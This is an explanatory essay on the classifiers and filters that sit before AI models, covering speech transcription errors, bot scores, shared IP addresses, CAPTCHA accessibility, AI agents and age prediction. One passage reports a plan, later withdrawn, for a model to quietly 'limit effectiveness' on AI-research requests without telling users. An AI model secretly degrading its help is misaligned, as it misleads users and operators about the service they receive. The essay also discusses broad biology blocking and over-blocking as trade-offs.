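# Classifiers that decide whose input reaches an AI model

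## What stands between a person and the model

A request to an AI assistant usually goes through several programs before it reaches a language model. One program estimates whether the sender is a bot, another turns speech into text, and another screens the text for abuse or danger. A gate is any automated step before the model that can block, delay, alter or redirect an input. The core model is the language model that answers whatever the gates let through. The pipeline is the gates and the core model, in the order an input reaches them.

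Gates make errors, and those errors can affect some groups of people more than others. The stakes are clearest in public services, where a person who can't get through often has no other provider to try. Governments are now adding AI to these services. ICAR (2026), India's agricultural research council, reported the February launch of Bharat-VISTAAR, which gives farmers AI-powered information in their own language by phone. In July, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (2026) announced in *Just say your request* that people could now speak to Diia.AI, the assistant on the state's services portal. Britain is buying a voice system for its whole public sector. *GOV Voice* (2026), a procurement record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists a contract award notice dated 7 September.

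The core model in such a service has normally had alignment training, which pushes its behaviour toward what its developer intends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, describes the behaviour the company trains its models toward. This training changes the model, so it affects only how the model responds to inputs that reach it. A model trained to tolerate poor spelling can't help a caller whose recording the speech service discarded, and if the word "fertilizer" reaches the model as "food", it may well answer about food.

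### One question, gate by gate

Suppose a farmer in Bihar opens a government app and asks aloud, in Hindi, which medicine to put on her wheat. Suppose also that the app has every gate that one real service or another uses (few would have them all). Her question then takes this route:

sign-in → bot filter → turn detector → recording check → language choice → speech recognizer → translation → personal-data check → router and input guardrail → misuse classifier → core model

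The sign-in step receives her account details and passes on a session. For example, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that GOV.UK Chat, Britain's text assistant for government guidance, opened in May to people who sign in to the government's app with a One Login account. The bot filter then receives technical data sent with the request, such as headers and browser signals, and passes the request on if the sender looks human.

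The turn detector receives a stream of audio, determines when the user has stopped speaking, and commits the preceding speech as one turn. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) treats this step as standard in voice services. If a user pauses to think, the model may receive only the first half of her sentence.

*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) follows a recording through the next few steps in FarmerChat, a farm-advice assistant from the organisation Digital Green that has answered millions of questions. The recording goes to an outside speech provider, which varies by country and language, so a person or system must first identify the language the farmer speaks. The provider, rather than Digital Green, accepts or rejects the clip based on its length and noise. If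 it accepts the clip, it returns a transcript, which every later step treats as if the farmer had typed it.

That transcript can contain errors that change the speaker's meaning. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequent confusion in FarmerChat's recordings turned *davā*, medicine, into *dāvā*, a claim, which happened 335 times. Fertilizer became food 194 times. They also used a language model to compare one commercial recognizer's transcripts with human ones, and by that measure the farmer's point was lost in 6% of low-noise clips and 10% of high-noise ones. These percentages probably don't apply widely, because they come from one recognizer, farm recordings from India and a language model's judgements, but transcription errors will change speakers' meaning in other settings too.

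Some services then translate the person's words. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) covers five farm advisory services in Kenya and Bihar. All five run speech recognition and machine translation before the language model, and poor support for less common languages hurt the quality of the whole chain.

Once the question is text, it faces different gates. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record of October 2025, describes a check for personal data that rejects any question containing something shaped like a phone number, an email address or a card number, and tells the user. A farmer who adds her number so that somebody can call her back has to start again. The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that then sorts questions by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, something official guidance can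 answer) and an input guardrail that blocks inappropriate ones. The guardrail is another call to a language model, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both sorted and answered questions, so an aligned model can also serve as a gate, though its task at that point is to sort the question rather than to help the person.

Finally, the company behind the core model may run its own classifier. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. It sends many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which is known as fallback. The core model receives only the text that remains after all these steps.

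A cascade is a voice system that turns speech into text and then passes the text to a language model. Newer designs feed the audio straight into a speech model. *VISAGENT* (2026), a design for public-service hotlines, combines such a model with routing to specialised agents. Using the audio directly removes the intermediate transcript and its errors, but the sign-in, bot filter and router can all remain. It also removes some evidence, because there is no transcript to score. This is one reason Singh and colleagues kept their transcripts.

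### The case for gates

A farmer's question passes through many checks before it reaches the model, and most of them are there for good reasons. An open service attracts automated traffic and people trying to trick it, and each request that reaches a large language model costs money to answer. Cost is also a reason to turn away sincere people. According to the OECD, Poland's state assistant keeps to public services partly to avoid paying to answer general-knowledge questions.

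Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a phone line that handles about a million calls a month. Software transcribes what the caller says, works out the reason for the call, and either points the caller to a self-service option or connects an adviser. The system has no large language model at its core, but its first stages are the same as in systems that do. DWP's *Conversational Platform* describes moving callers to digital channels as "the most effective way to reduce costs". Sorting calls badly can exclude people, but not sorting them would lengthen the queue, which also excludes people.

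Child safety needs gates because a model can't treat a child differently without a signal that the user is a child, and the text of a question rarely reveals the user's age. Other gates screen the content itself. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audits a classifier meant to keep TikTok safe for children by flagging adult content, suicide and other harmful material.

The strongest argument for these classifiers is the risk of dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Intent is hard to infer from a biology request because legitimate work can also involve pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came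 out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have also denied access to people working in other fields.

A separate classifier is useful because the core model's own training sometimes fails, and the classifier may not fail on the same inputs. Developers call this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says its purpose is to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures.

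Many people would accept wrongly blocking a thousand biology students if one missed request could help somebody make a weapon. That reasoning does not apply to a benefits helpline, where a missed request may waste a little computing time but a false alarm leaves somebody without an answer.

### How a gate decides

Most classifier gates measure some features of the input, combine them into a score, compare the score with a threshold and take an action. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, describes its version in *Bot scores*. A trained classifier turns features such as headers, session characteristics and browser signals into a score from 1 to 99, and the website's owner writes rules that act on the score. The sample rules in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* block a score of 1 and challenge scores from 2 to 29. A low score means a likely bot, so these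 rules act on scores below a threshold, whereas gates more often act on scores above one.

Cloudflare retrains its classifier frequently, so the scores can change even when an owner's rule stays the same. It advises owners to review their rules from time to time.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of moving a threshold. A classifier receives 10,000 requests in a day, 9,800 legitimate and 200 abusive, and scores each from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to be abusive. Of the legitimate requests, 800 come from people whose accents or old phones raise their scores.

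| | Threshold at 80 | Threshold at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests stopped | 120 | 180 |
| Abusive requests missed | 80 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests stopped (false positives) | 98 | 490 |
| False positives among the 800 | 24 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Pass rate for the 800 | 97% | 80% |
| Pass rate for the other 9,000 | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Lowering the threshold stops 60 more abusive requests and 392 more legitimate ones. The false positive rate, meaning the share of legitimate inputs that the gate wrongly acts on, rises to 5% overall, but the smaller group is affected much more. Its pass rate, the share of a group's legitimate inputs reaching the gate that get through it intact, drops to 80%, so one legitimate request in five fails, compared with fewer than one in 25 for everybody else. The same people still have to pass the next gate. Legitimate requests also make up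 most of what the gate now stops, 490 out of 670, because they far outnumber abusive ones.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. In its August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic still has the classifier stop some requests that are very likely harmless, as a deliberate safety margin.

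Whether a person's input reaches the model also depends on which classifier the operator picks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, on the same 257,210 sentences, all of which had passed four training-data filters. The strictest guard model labelled 10,800 of them unsafe (4.2%), and the most lenient labelled 3,921 (1.5%). The counts do not show which model was right, but they do mean that one service can accept a person's sentence while another blocks it.

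### What the user can notice

A score above the threshold can lead to quite different treatment.

| Action | What the gate does | Can the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the input and returns an error or refusal | Yes, though often not the reason |
| Challenge | Demands a puzzle, a code or other proof first | Yes |
| Slow down | Delays the input or limits how many a user may send | Partly; a delay can look like a bad connection |
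| Reroute | Sends the input to another model, agent or channel | Only if the service shows it |
| Degrade | Lets the input through but weakens the help it gets | Hardly ever without a notice |
| Drop | Discards the input, or part of it, without a reply | Total silence, yes; a missing part, rarely |
| Distort | Passes on an altered input, such as a wrong transcript | Only if the text is on screen or the answer is plainly off |

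A company can choose whether to tell users that it has degraded an answer, and Anthropic has chosen differently at different times. Fable 5 was originally going to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy in June 2026 after an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Despite this advantage, Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind now fall back visibly.

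Distortion is harder to fix with a notice, because the service has no record that anything went wrong. In production, FarmerChat does not check whether a transcript makes sense. The language model answers a garbled question as fluently as a clean one, and the farmer gets confident advice about something she never asked. Singh and colleagues have designed a gate that would mark doubtful farming words so the model could hedge or ask her to confirm, but they have not yet measured how well it works.

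### Silent exclusion

Silent exclusion occurs when a gate blocks a user's input, nobody tells the user, and the model's evaluation does not record the loss. A loss can go unrecorded even when the user is told about it. GOV.UK Chat tells users when it rejects a question for containing personal data, but according to DSIT it stores a question only after finding it valid and free of such data, so the team that later studies the stored questions does not have the rejected ones. This protects privacy, and recording only the number of rejections would fill most of the gap.

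On the benefits phone line, by contrast, a caller may never learn that the software misheard her, but DWP keeps reports of what each caller said and what action followed, and staff use them to tune the software. DWP puts the success rate of its speech recognition at 97%. If that means 97% of calls, the software fails on about 30,000 calls a month. Callers can at least ask for a human agent.

When the input is distorted, the farmer can still receive a fluent answer, and an evaluator who compares that answer with the transcript may well mark it correct.

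Evaluators also miss cases because they usually start from the people who got in. The pilots in GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covered 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 users, and the team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. The team also tests the router separately, so it does examine some of its gates, but neither the pilots nor the router tests can count people who never managed to sign in. Even an audit of a gate can miss a problem if it checks only the gate's decisions. Subasi and Chudziak found a gap between languages in the input their video classifier received, but could not detect one in its decisions.

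Habit also plays a part. Mozilla's AI company argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern, and for years outsiders could observe them only through unexplained refusals. People can at least complain about a refusal. But when the speech provider rejects a farmer's clip, no transcript exists, so she is missing from every test that starts with transcripts.

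## Bot filters: network addresses and CAPTCHAs

A bot filter judges a request by its technical data, so it can turn a person away because of her phone, her browser or her mobile network, whatever she asked. (Detectors that judge whole accounts or pieces of writing are a different kind of check, and so are selfie checks.)

### From request to score

When the farmer in Bihar sends her question, the server also receives her IP address, which the network needs to return the answer, and details of how her device set up the encrypted connection. Her browser sends its name and version too. The server can also observe things such as the time and the place where the request arrived. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls this information "inherently imprecise", because the server has no control over the device that sends it.

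The crudest use of these signals is address reputation. An operator keeps a list of addresses that have sent spam or attacks, and blocks or slows traffic from them.

Cloudflare uses several detectors to produce its bot scores. One compares every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives a confident match a score of 1. Another puts a small script in the web page to catch headless browsers, which a program operates with no visible window. A trained classifier produces most of the other scores. A cookie links the requests in a session, so one odd request is less likely to give a real visitor a bad score. People who block cookies presumably lose some of that protection.

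The score blocks visitors only if the site owner sets a rule that uses it, so an accident on 18 November 2025 affected owners differently depending on their rules. Cloudflare (2025) reported that a database change doubled the size of the file that lists the traits its classifier uses. Part of the network failed. Traffic kept flowing through the company's older proxy software, but every request got a score of zero, which officially means that the system never evaluated it. Rules that block low scores, such as everything under 30, also block zeros, so owners with these rules turned away large numbers of real visitors. Owners whose rules ignored the score saw no effect.

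An owner can also write a rule that uses no score. A rate limit caps the number of requests one source, often an IP address, may send in a given time. Rate limits protect a service from overload, but those based on IP addresses treat each address as one user.

### Why so many people share an address

IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that the registries handed out the largest blocks decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe, and had nothing left to allocate by the early 2010s. So countries where most people came online later had to manage with fewer addresses. IPv4's successor, IPv6, has plenty, but providers have been slow to adopt it.

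In the meantime, internet providers use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). A home router does a small version of this when it replaces the private addresses of the phones and laptops in a house with one public address as their traffic leaves. With CGNAT, the provider makes a second swap inside its own network, so hundreds or even thousands of subscribers appear under a single public address. Subscribers don't choose this and normally don't know about it. A virtual private network (VPN) also puts many people behind one address, but they usually sign up for it.

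CGNAT is common in mobile networks, which people in poorer countries depend on heavily. When Giotsas and Fayed compared each country's internet users with its registered addresses, large parts of Africa and South Asia had the most users per address, and Australia, Canada, Europe and the United States had the fewest. Shared addresses make up an especially large proportion of all addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African networks also had the largest number of different browsers behind each shared address, which suggests that more people share each one. But by raw count, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues found the most shared addresses in Brazil, India and the United States, in *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*.

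A rate limit on each network address can block ordinary users who share an address while letting a scraper through. Consider a hypothetical service that accepts 100 requests a minute from each address, where each person using its assistant sends about five. A family of three sends about 15 and stays well under the limit. Forty people sharing one address send about 200, so the service refuses about half of their requests. A scraper with its own address can send 100 a minute, about twenty times as many as each person, without having any refused.

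Blocking a shared network address is worse than limiting it, because one subscriber's spam can get everyone who uses the address shut out. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned in 2015 that blocking such an address could affect a provider's whole subscriber base.

### What Cloudflare measured

Nothing in a web request shows that it came from a shared address, so Cloudflare's researchers had to build their own set of labelled examples. They used more than 9,000 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, and traced the route from each probe to its own public address. If the route passed through the address range reserved for CGNAT, the provider was very probably sharing addresses. They also searched the public names that providers give their addresses for abbreviations such as "cgnat", then checked customer and market reports to confirm that those providers used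 CGNAT. For VPNs, they collected addresses from public directories and bought subscriptions. This gave them 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 that belonged to neither group.

They then trained a classifier on a 1% sample of web traffic. Variety was a better clue than volume, because a thousand people use many different browsers and visit unrelated sites, while a single busy scanning program sends many similar requests. The classifier also used data from neighbouring addresses, since providers tend to set aside whole blocks for sharing while VPN addresses are more scattered. It was 98% accurate on blocks of addresses it had not trained on, and 96% accurate on separate data from proxies and a mobile provider. Its results are harder to check for providers that host no probe and give their addresses unhelpful names.

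With the addresses sorted, the researchers could compare how Cloudflare's bot score and its customers' rules treated them.

| | Shared addresses (CGNAT) | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often rate limits hit an address | Three times as often | Baseline |

Judging by the medians, the bot score treated a typical address of either kind almost the same. The means differ because some of the other addresses send only automated traffic. Shared addresses mostly stay below 15%, as expected when many ordinary people use each one. By Cloudflare's own score, traffic from shared addresses was therefore more human on average than the rest. Website owners still rate-limited those addresses three times as often, so rules based on addresses can be uneven even when the classifier is not.

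Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many people's requests add up under one address, as in the example of the forty users. Data in the presentation of the same research supports this, with a shared address sending about 16 times as many requests as an unshared one.

Cloudflare is assessing its own product here, and it attributes the problem to its customers' rules rather than its own classifier. That may well be right, but the matching medians are weaker evidence of an unbiased classifier than they seem. Equal bot rates don't establish equal false positive rates, because the comparison has no independent record of which flagged requests came from people. Suppose the classifier flags 48 of every 1,000 requests from each of two addresses. If 40 of the flagged requests at the first address and 20 at the second really are from bots, it has wrongly flagged eight requests from people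 at the first and 28 at the second.

The threefold difference is also measured in addresses, so it doesn't show how many people lost requests or for how long. The data come from all kinds of websites, not AI services in particular, though a rate limit works the same way for a language model as for a news page.

Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) set out a plan to feed information about shared addresses into the bot classifier, which may partly explain why its medians match. The company also planned to raise rate limits for those addresses, but only conservatively. In the example, a limit ten times higher would let all forty people through, but it would also let a scraper hiding among them send another 800 requests a minute. A service with a sign-in can avoid this trade-off by counting requests per account, except on the sign-in page itself, where it needs another method.

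### CAPTCHAs and disabled users

Many filters respond to a suspicious request with a challenge instead of blocking it, so a person mistaken for a bot can still get through. The challenge is usually a CAPTCHA, a task that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. People who can't do the task are still kept out.

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), a draft note for the web standards body W3C, explains why this happens so often. Blind people use screen readers, which turn a page into speech or braille but can't read distorted letters in a picture. Web designers normally solve this by attaching a written description to the image, but a CAPTCHA's description would contain the answer, and any bot could read it too.

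Designers offer audio CAPTCHAs for people who can't see the visual ones. Because programs can also recognise speech, the designers distort the words and add heavy background noise. In an early test of Hotmail's audio CAPTCHA, none of the four listeners could understand it, though all had good hearing. Audio is also harder to study than a picture because it is gone once it has played. Few audio CAPTCHAs have a reliable replay button, let alone pause and rewind, and asking to hear one again often brings up a new puzzle. The user's screen reader may also be speaking while the audio plays.

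A deaf-blind person who reads with a braille display can use neither version. Both also tend to require English, so the farmer might fail as well. Replacing the letters with a logic puzzle creates a barrier for people with learning or cognitive disabilities instead, and even simple arithmetic can stop somebody with dyscalculia.

It is hard to say how many people this affects. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the accessibility group WebAIM, covers 1,780 people who answered in July and August 2026. Of these, 115 (6.5%) were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing, though some of them can probably hear well enough to try an audio challenge. WebAIM also surveyed whoever chose to respond, so the percentage may not apply to screen reader users in general.

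In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from December 2023 and January 2024, CAPTCHAs ranked as the worst problem on the web "by a notable margin". This is the most recent ranking, as the 2026 results don't include one. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as the others to pick CAPTCHAs. However, the question described CAPTCHAs as images of text, and many websites have since moved to other kinds.

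Other kinds of CAPTCHA can still be inaccessible. The Luxembourg government's accessibility site, accessibilite.public.lu, scanned 821 public websites and found CAPTCHAs on 101 of them (*CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility*, 2025). At least 53 of those used a version of Google's reCAPTCHA that can ask visitors to pick out objects in pictures. These sites belong to town halls and other public institutions, where an inaccessible CAPTCHA on a contact form may now also break accessibility law.

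Sajka and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA sometimes withheld its sound version and showed a message that began "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries". Google had some reason to distrust the sound version, because researchers at the University of Maryland had solved it 90% of the time using Google's own speech recognition. But if the message is accurate, neighbours' traffic on a shared address could leave a blind person without the only version she can use. Neither the W3C note nor the Cloudflare study measured how often that happens.

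Operators may not notice any of this. Cloudflare's 2021 article describes a "challenge solve rate", the share of challenged requests whose senders solve the challenge and so count as human. This rate doesn't distinguish a blind person who gives up from a bot that the filter correctly stopped. The person probably won't tell the operator, either, since about two-thirds of respondents to WebAIM's earlier survey rarely or never reported barriers to a website's owner.

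### Alternatives to the puzzle

The simplest alternative is to check visitors without setting them a task. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA tracks how a visitor uses the site and returns a score. Sajka and colleagues welcome such invisible checks because there is no task to fail. But when the score is uncertain, the website's owner decides what happens next, and may well fall back on an old-fashioned CAPTCHA.

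The score may also be wrong more often for some people. Many invisible checks compare signs such as mouse movements with those of a normal visitor. Screen reader users mostly navigate with a keyboard, so the Luxembourg site warns that these checks could misjudge them. This is plausible, but neither the site nor Sajka and colleagues give an error rate. Owners could find out fairly easily by asking some screen reader users to try their own website.

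Invisible checks also need data about the visitor. Sajka and colleagues noticed that people using assistive technology could face the traditional puzzle again if they browse privately or block cookies. Many disabled people would rather not reveal their disability to a website, so being watched may harm them more than other visitors. Refusing may also harm them more, since they could then have to solve the puzzle.

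Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation that takes a few seconds. One visitor hardly notices, but the computing time adds up for somebody running thousands of bots. Visitors don't have to see, hear or remember anything, and the Luxembourg site rates the method well on both accessibility and privacy. The calculation takes longer on old devices. Some versions also set harder calculations for visitors with a poor reputation, so somebody with a cheap phone on a shared address could wait the longest.

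Companies can also improve the challenge itself. Cloudflare, which serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, has redesigned its challenge page around AAA accessibility standards, the strictest level in the W3C's guidelines. This should make the page easier to read and operate, but it doesn't change who has to face it. In earlier experiments, screen reader users did well on a challenge that let them identify a familiar object from either a picture or a sound, but nobody had tested how well it kept bots out.

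With cryptographic tokens, a person who passes one check can skip later ones. In Privacy Pass, one party checks the visitor, for instance by having her solve a challenge, and an issuer then gives her browser a batch of tokens. When another website would have challenged her, the browser hands over a token instead. The website can verify that the token is genuine but can't use it to link her to any earlier visit. Each token works only once, and the issuer can't cancel tokens it has already given out if their holder starts to misbehave.

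If the first check is a CAPTCHA that a blind person can't solve, she never gets a token. Sajka and colleagues suggest accepting other proofs at that point, such as a fingerprint. They also discuss a Cloudflare scheme in which people prove that they hold a security device from a known manufacturer. Each person can choose a device that suits her, but she has to own one.

Newer tokens could help with shared addresses as well. They would let a visitor prove that she has stayed within a request limit without revealing who she is, so a website could count requests per person instead of per address. Cloudflare says this work is still at an early stage.

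Tokens could also exclude people. Once websites can demand proof of one thing, they can demand proof of others. Cloudflare's 2026 article gives two worrying examples. Requiring a device that its maker vouches for would shut out people with older devices, and requiring an Apple or Google account would shut out people who use neither. Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device and browser and use them to get onto the web. If approval from certain manufacturers becomes the only proof that works, the company writes, "we should stop". The test is a good one, but Cloudflare can't make website owners apply it.

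### AI agents that act for a person

All these methods try to tell people from programs, and AI agents make that distinction less useful. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, often on other people's websites. Cloudflare reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is now automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. It sees "no meaningful difference" between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them, but a bot filter may well treat the two differently. If the agent is contacting an AI service, the filter can block it before it reaches the core model, leaving the person who is using the agent without an answer.

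Disabled people have particular reasons to use agents. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 40.6% of respondents commonly used AI for guidance with an online task. Fewer probably use agents, since that means handing over the task rather than getting help with it.

Some blind people already have language models solve CAPTCHAs for them, with a high success rate, according to the Luxembourg site. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a transcript in which one of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models kept going over the same few pictures until the challenge expired. One transcript doesn't show how well agents solve CAPTCHAs in general. CAPTCHAs that agents can solve no longer keep bots out, but any that stop agents also stop blind people who rely on an agent to solve them.

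*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes blocked access to security rules, filters that mistake agents for scrapers, and owners who block agents on purpose. Site owners can now block agents more selectively. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents in November. AiSeek's summary, *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), lists three settings for each supported agent: allow it, block it, or block it only on pages with ads.

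These settings apply to the agent, whoever is using it. A blind woman whose agent fills in a form she can't operate gets the same treatment as somebody using an agent to save a few minutes. A website could exempt disabled people only if it knew who they were, and Sajka and colleagues report that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose special registration strongly because of the privacy risk and stigma.

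Agents can identify themselves with cryptographic signatures. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and others sign requests from their platforms, so a website can check where a request came from without relying on its address. Lee, in *The age of agents*, presents these signatures as a way to recognise agents that users direct. However, a signature identifies the platform, not the person. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) notes that agents act for millions of people, while only the intermediary is visible to servers.

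AI agents pose much the same problem as shared addresses. Many people use one agent, so a website that penalizes the agent for one person's abuse penalizes all of them. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes what is now a partial remedy. Websites can use a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account, to act against that account without affecting the agent's other users. This will help only where the agent's company supplies the code and the website's owner writes rules that use it, and owners were slow to adjust their rules for shared addresses.

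Websites and AI companies disagree about what an agent is entitled to do. In 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of getting around websites' blocks. According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity replied that its agents were acting on specific users' requests and should be able to reach anything those users could. That principle would greatly help disabled people. Publishers reasonably object that an agent may fetch the text without displaying the page or its ads, and that they can't tell whether the text will serve one reader or help train a model. A scraper could also falsely claim to be acting for a user. Signed requests and per-user codes would strengthen Perplexity's case by making such claims easier to check.

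Agents might make the web easier for disabled people to use directly. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, points out that agents increasingly rely on the same infrastructure as assistive technology. A shop that improves its pages to win customers who use agents may therefore improve them for blind customers too. Flanagan thinks it is too early to know whether this will happen, but the W3C's proposed charter for a working group on agents lists two accessibility groups it should coordinate with.

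## Checks on age, identity and human authorship

A person who passes a bot filter, which examines her traffic, may still face checks on her age, identity or writing. One service estimates her age from how she uses it. Another requires a photo of her face and her passport before she can sign in. A survey may run her answers through a classifier that predicts whether a human wrote them.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

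In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a classifier that estimates whether a ChatGPT account on a consumer plan belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. Neither source gives the weight of each signal.

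The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered at signup. It can also change, so ChatGPT may start treating an adult who has used it for a year as a teenager. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, it applies the safer settings. New accounts have little history, so this default probably affects them most.

The classifier judges accounts, which more than one person may use. If a mother and her teenage son share a login, their questions and hours of use form a single profile, much as requests from neighbours who share a network address are grouped together.

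Since August, an account judged under 18 goes into a separate version of the service, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The account stays active and the core model still answers, so an adult placed there by mistake gets a weaker service rather than none. The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. If a user seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT steers her towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the solution. That may be good for a 14-year-old, but a 40-year-old at evening classes could find it maddening. (She would at least see no ads.)

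OpenAI is more open about its age checks than many operators of similar classifiers. A user whose account moves from the adult version to the teen version gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, and can look up their age category in the settings. But OpenAI doesn't flag individual answers, so the user may not know whether the adult version would have given a fuller reply.

### The case for predicting age

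OpenAI's argument starts from the principle that teen safety comes before privacy and freedom when they conflict (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025). OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that the technology is new and powerful, and that "minors need significant protection". Asking for a date of birth offers little protection, because a child can enter a false one.

Age prediction can also give adults more freedom. For example, OpenAI wants its model to help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, though the model should not give suicide instructions by default. A company that can't tell adults from children has to apply one rule to everybody, and a cautious rule would deny the writer this help. A novelist may still lose the help if the classifier mistakes them for a teenager, since OpenAI's January list of restricted material included depictions of self-harm.

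How well an age check protects children also depends on the service behind it. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. ChatGPT did not alert the parent, even when testers held longer conversations of up to an hour. Some of the other guardrails worked. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the rest. That would make wrong age predictions more serious, because an adult mistaken for a child could lose access to ChatGPT entirely.

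### What is known about its errors

OpenAI's announcements and help page contain no error rates. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people. The report came out while OpenAI was planning an erotic mode for adults, which it postponed indefinitely in March.

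The 12% covers only children whom the classifier missed. It doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes adults for minors. If ChatGPT had 500 million adult users, mistaking even 2% of them for minors would put 10 million adults in the teen version. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the missed children would increase that number.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, some of them paying subscribers, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics could trigger it. This is plausible given the published signals, but complaints can't show how common the errors are or whom they affect most.

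OpenAI could count the adults who prove their age after the classifier flags them as minors, which would give a minimum number of false positives. The count would miss adults who never bother with the check, can't complete it or refuse to try, and the mistake hurts these people for longest.

### The way back

An adult in the teen version can verify her age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. People in Italy, for example, may need both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the images. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

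In January OpenAI promised that users it had misjudged would always have "a fast, simple way to confirm their age". But according to the current help page, an adult whose account has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while in other situations people have to check whether their account offers verification. A fault in the mobile app also shows the option to people who can't use it. So an adult whose new account starts in the teen version may find it harder to verify their age than one who had the adult version first.

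The document must show the holder's full name, date of birth and a clear photo. Someone without a camera can use another device, and someone who can't take a selfie can use a document instead but must still upload a legible picture of it. People with neither a suitable document nor access to a camera have no obvious way to pass the check. Adults who look young may also have trouble if the selfie check estimates age from the face, because they would then need the document as well.

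Other people could pass the check but don't want to take it. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who would rather cancel their subscription and delete their account than send a selfie. Persona's deletion rule partly addresses that worry, but only for people who trust the company to follow it.

### Blind people and identity checks

Taking a selfie and photographing a document are both visual tasks. Oommen and Sharma (*Essential, Yet Overlooked*, 2026) studied how blind and low-vision people cope with identity checks that require them in American government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, though the paper also gives a secondary count of 13. Of the 16, 11 were totally blind and 14 had used government services.

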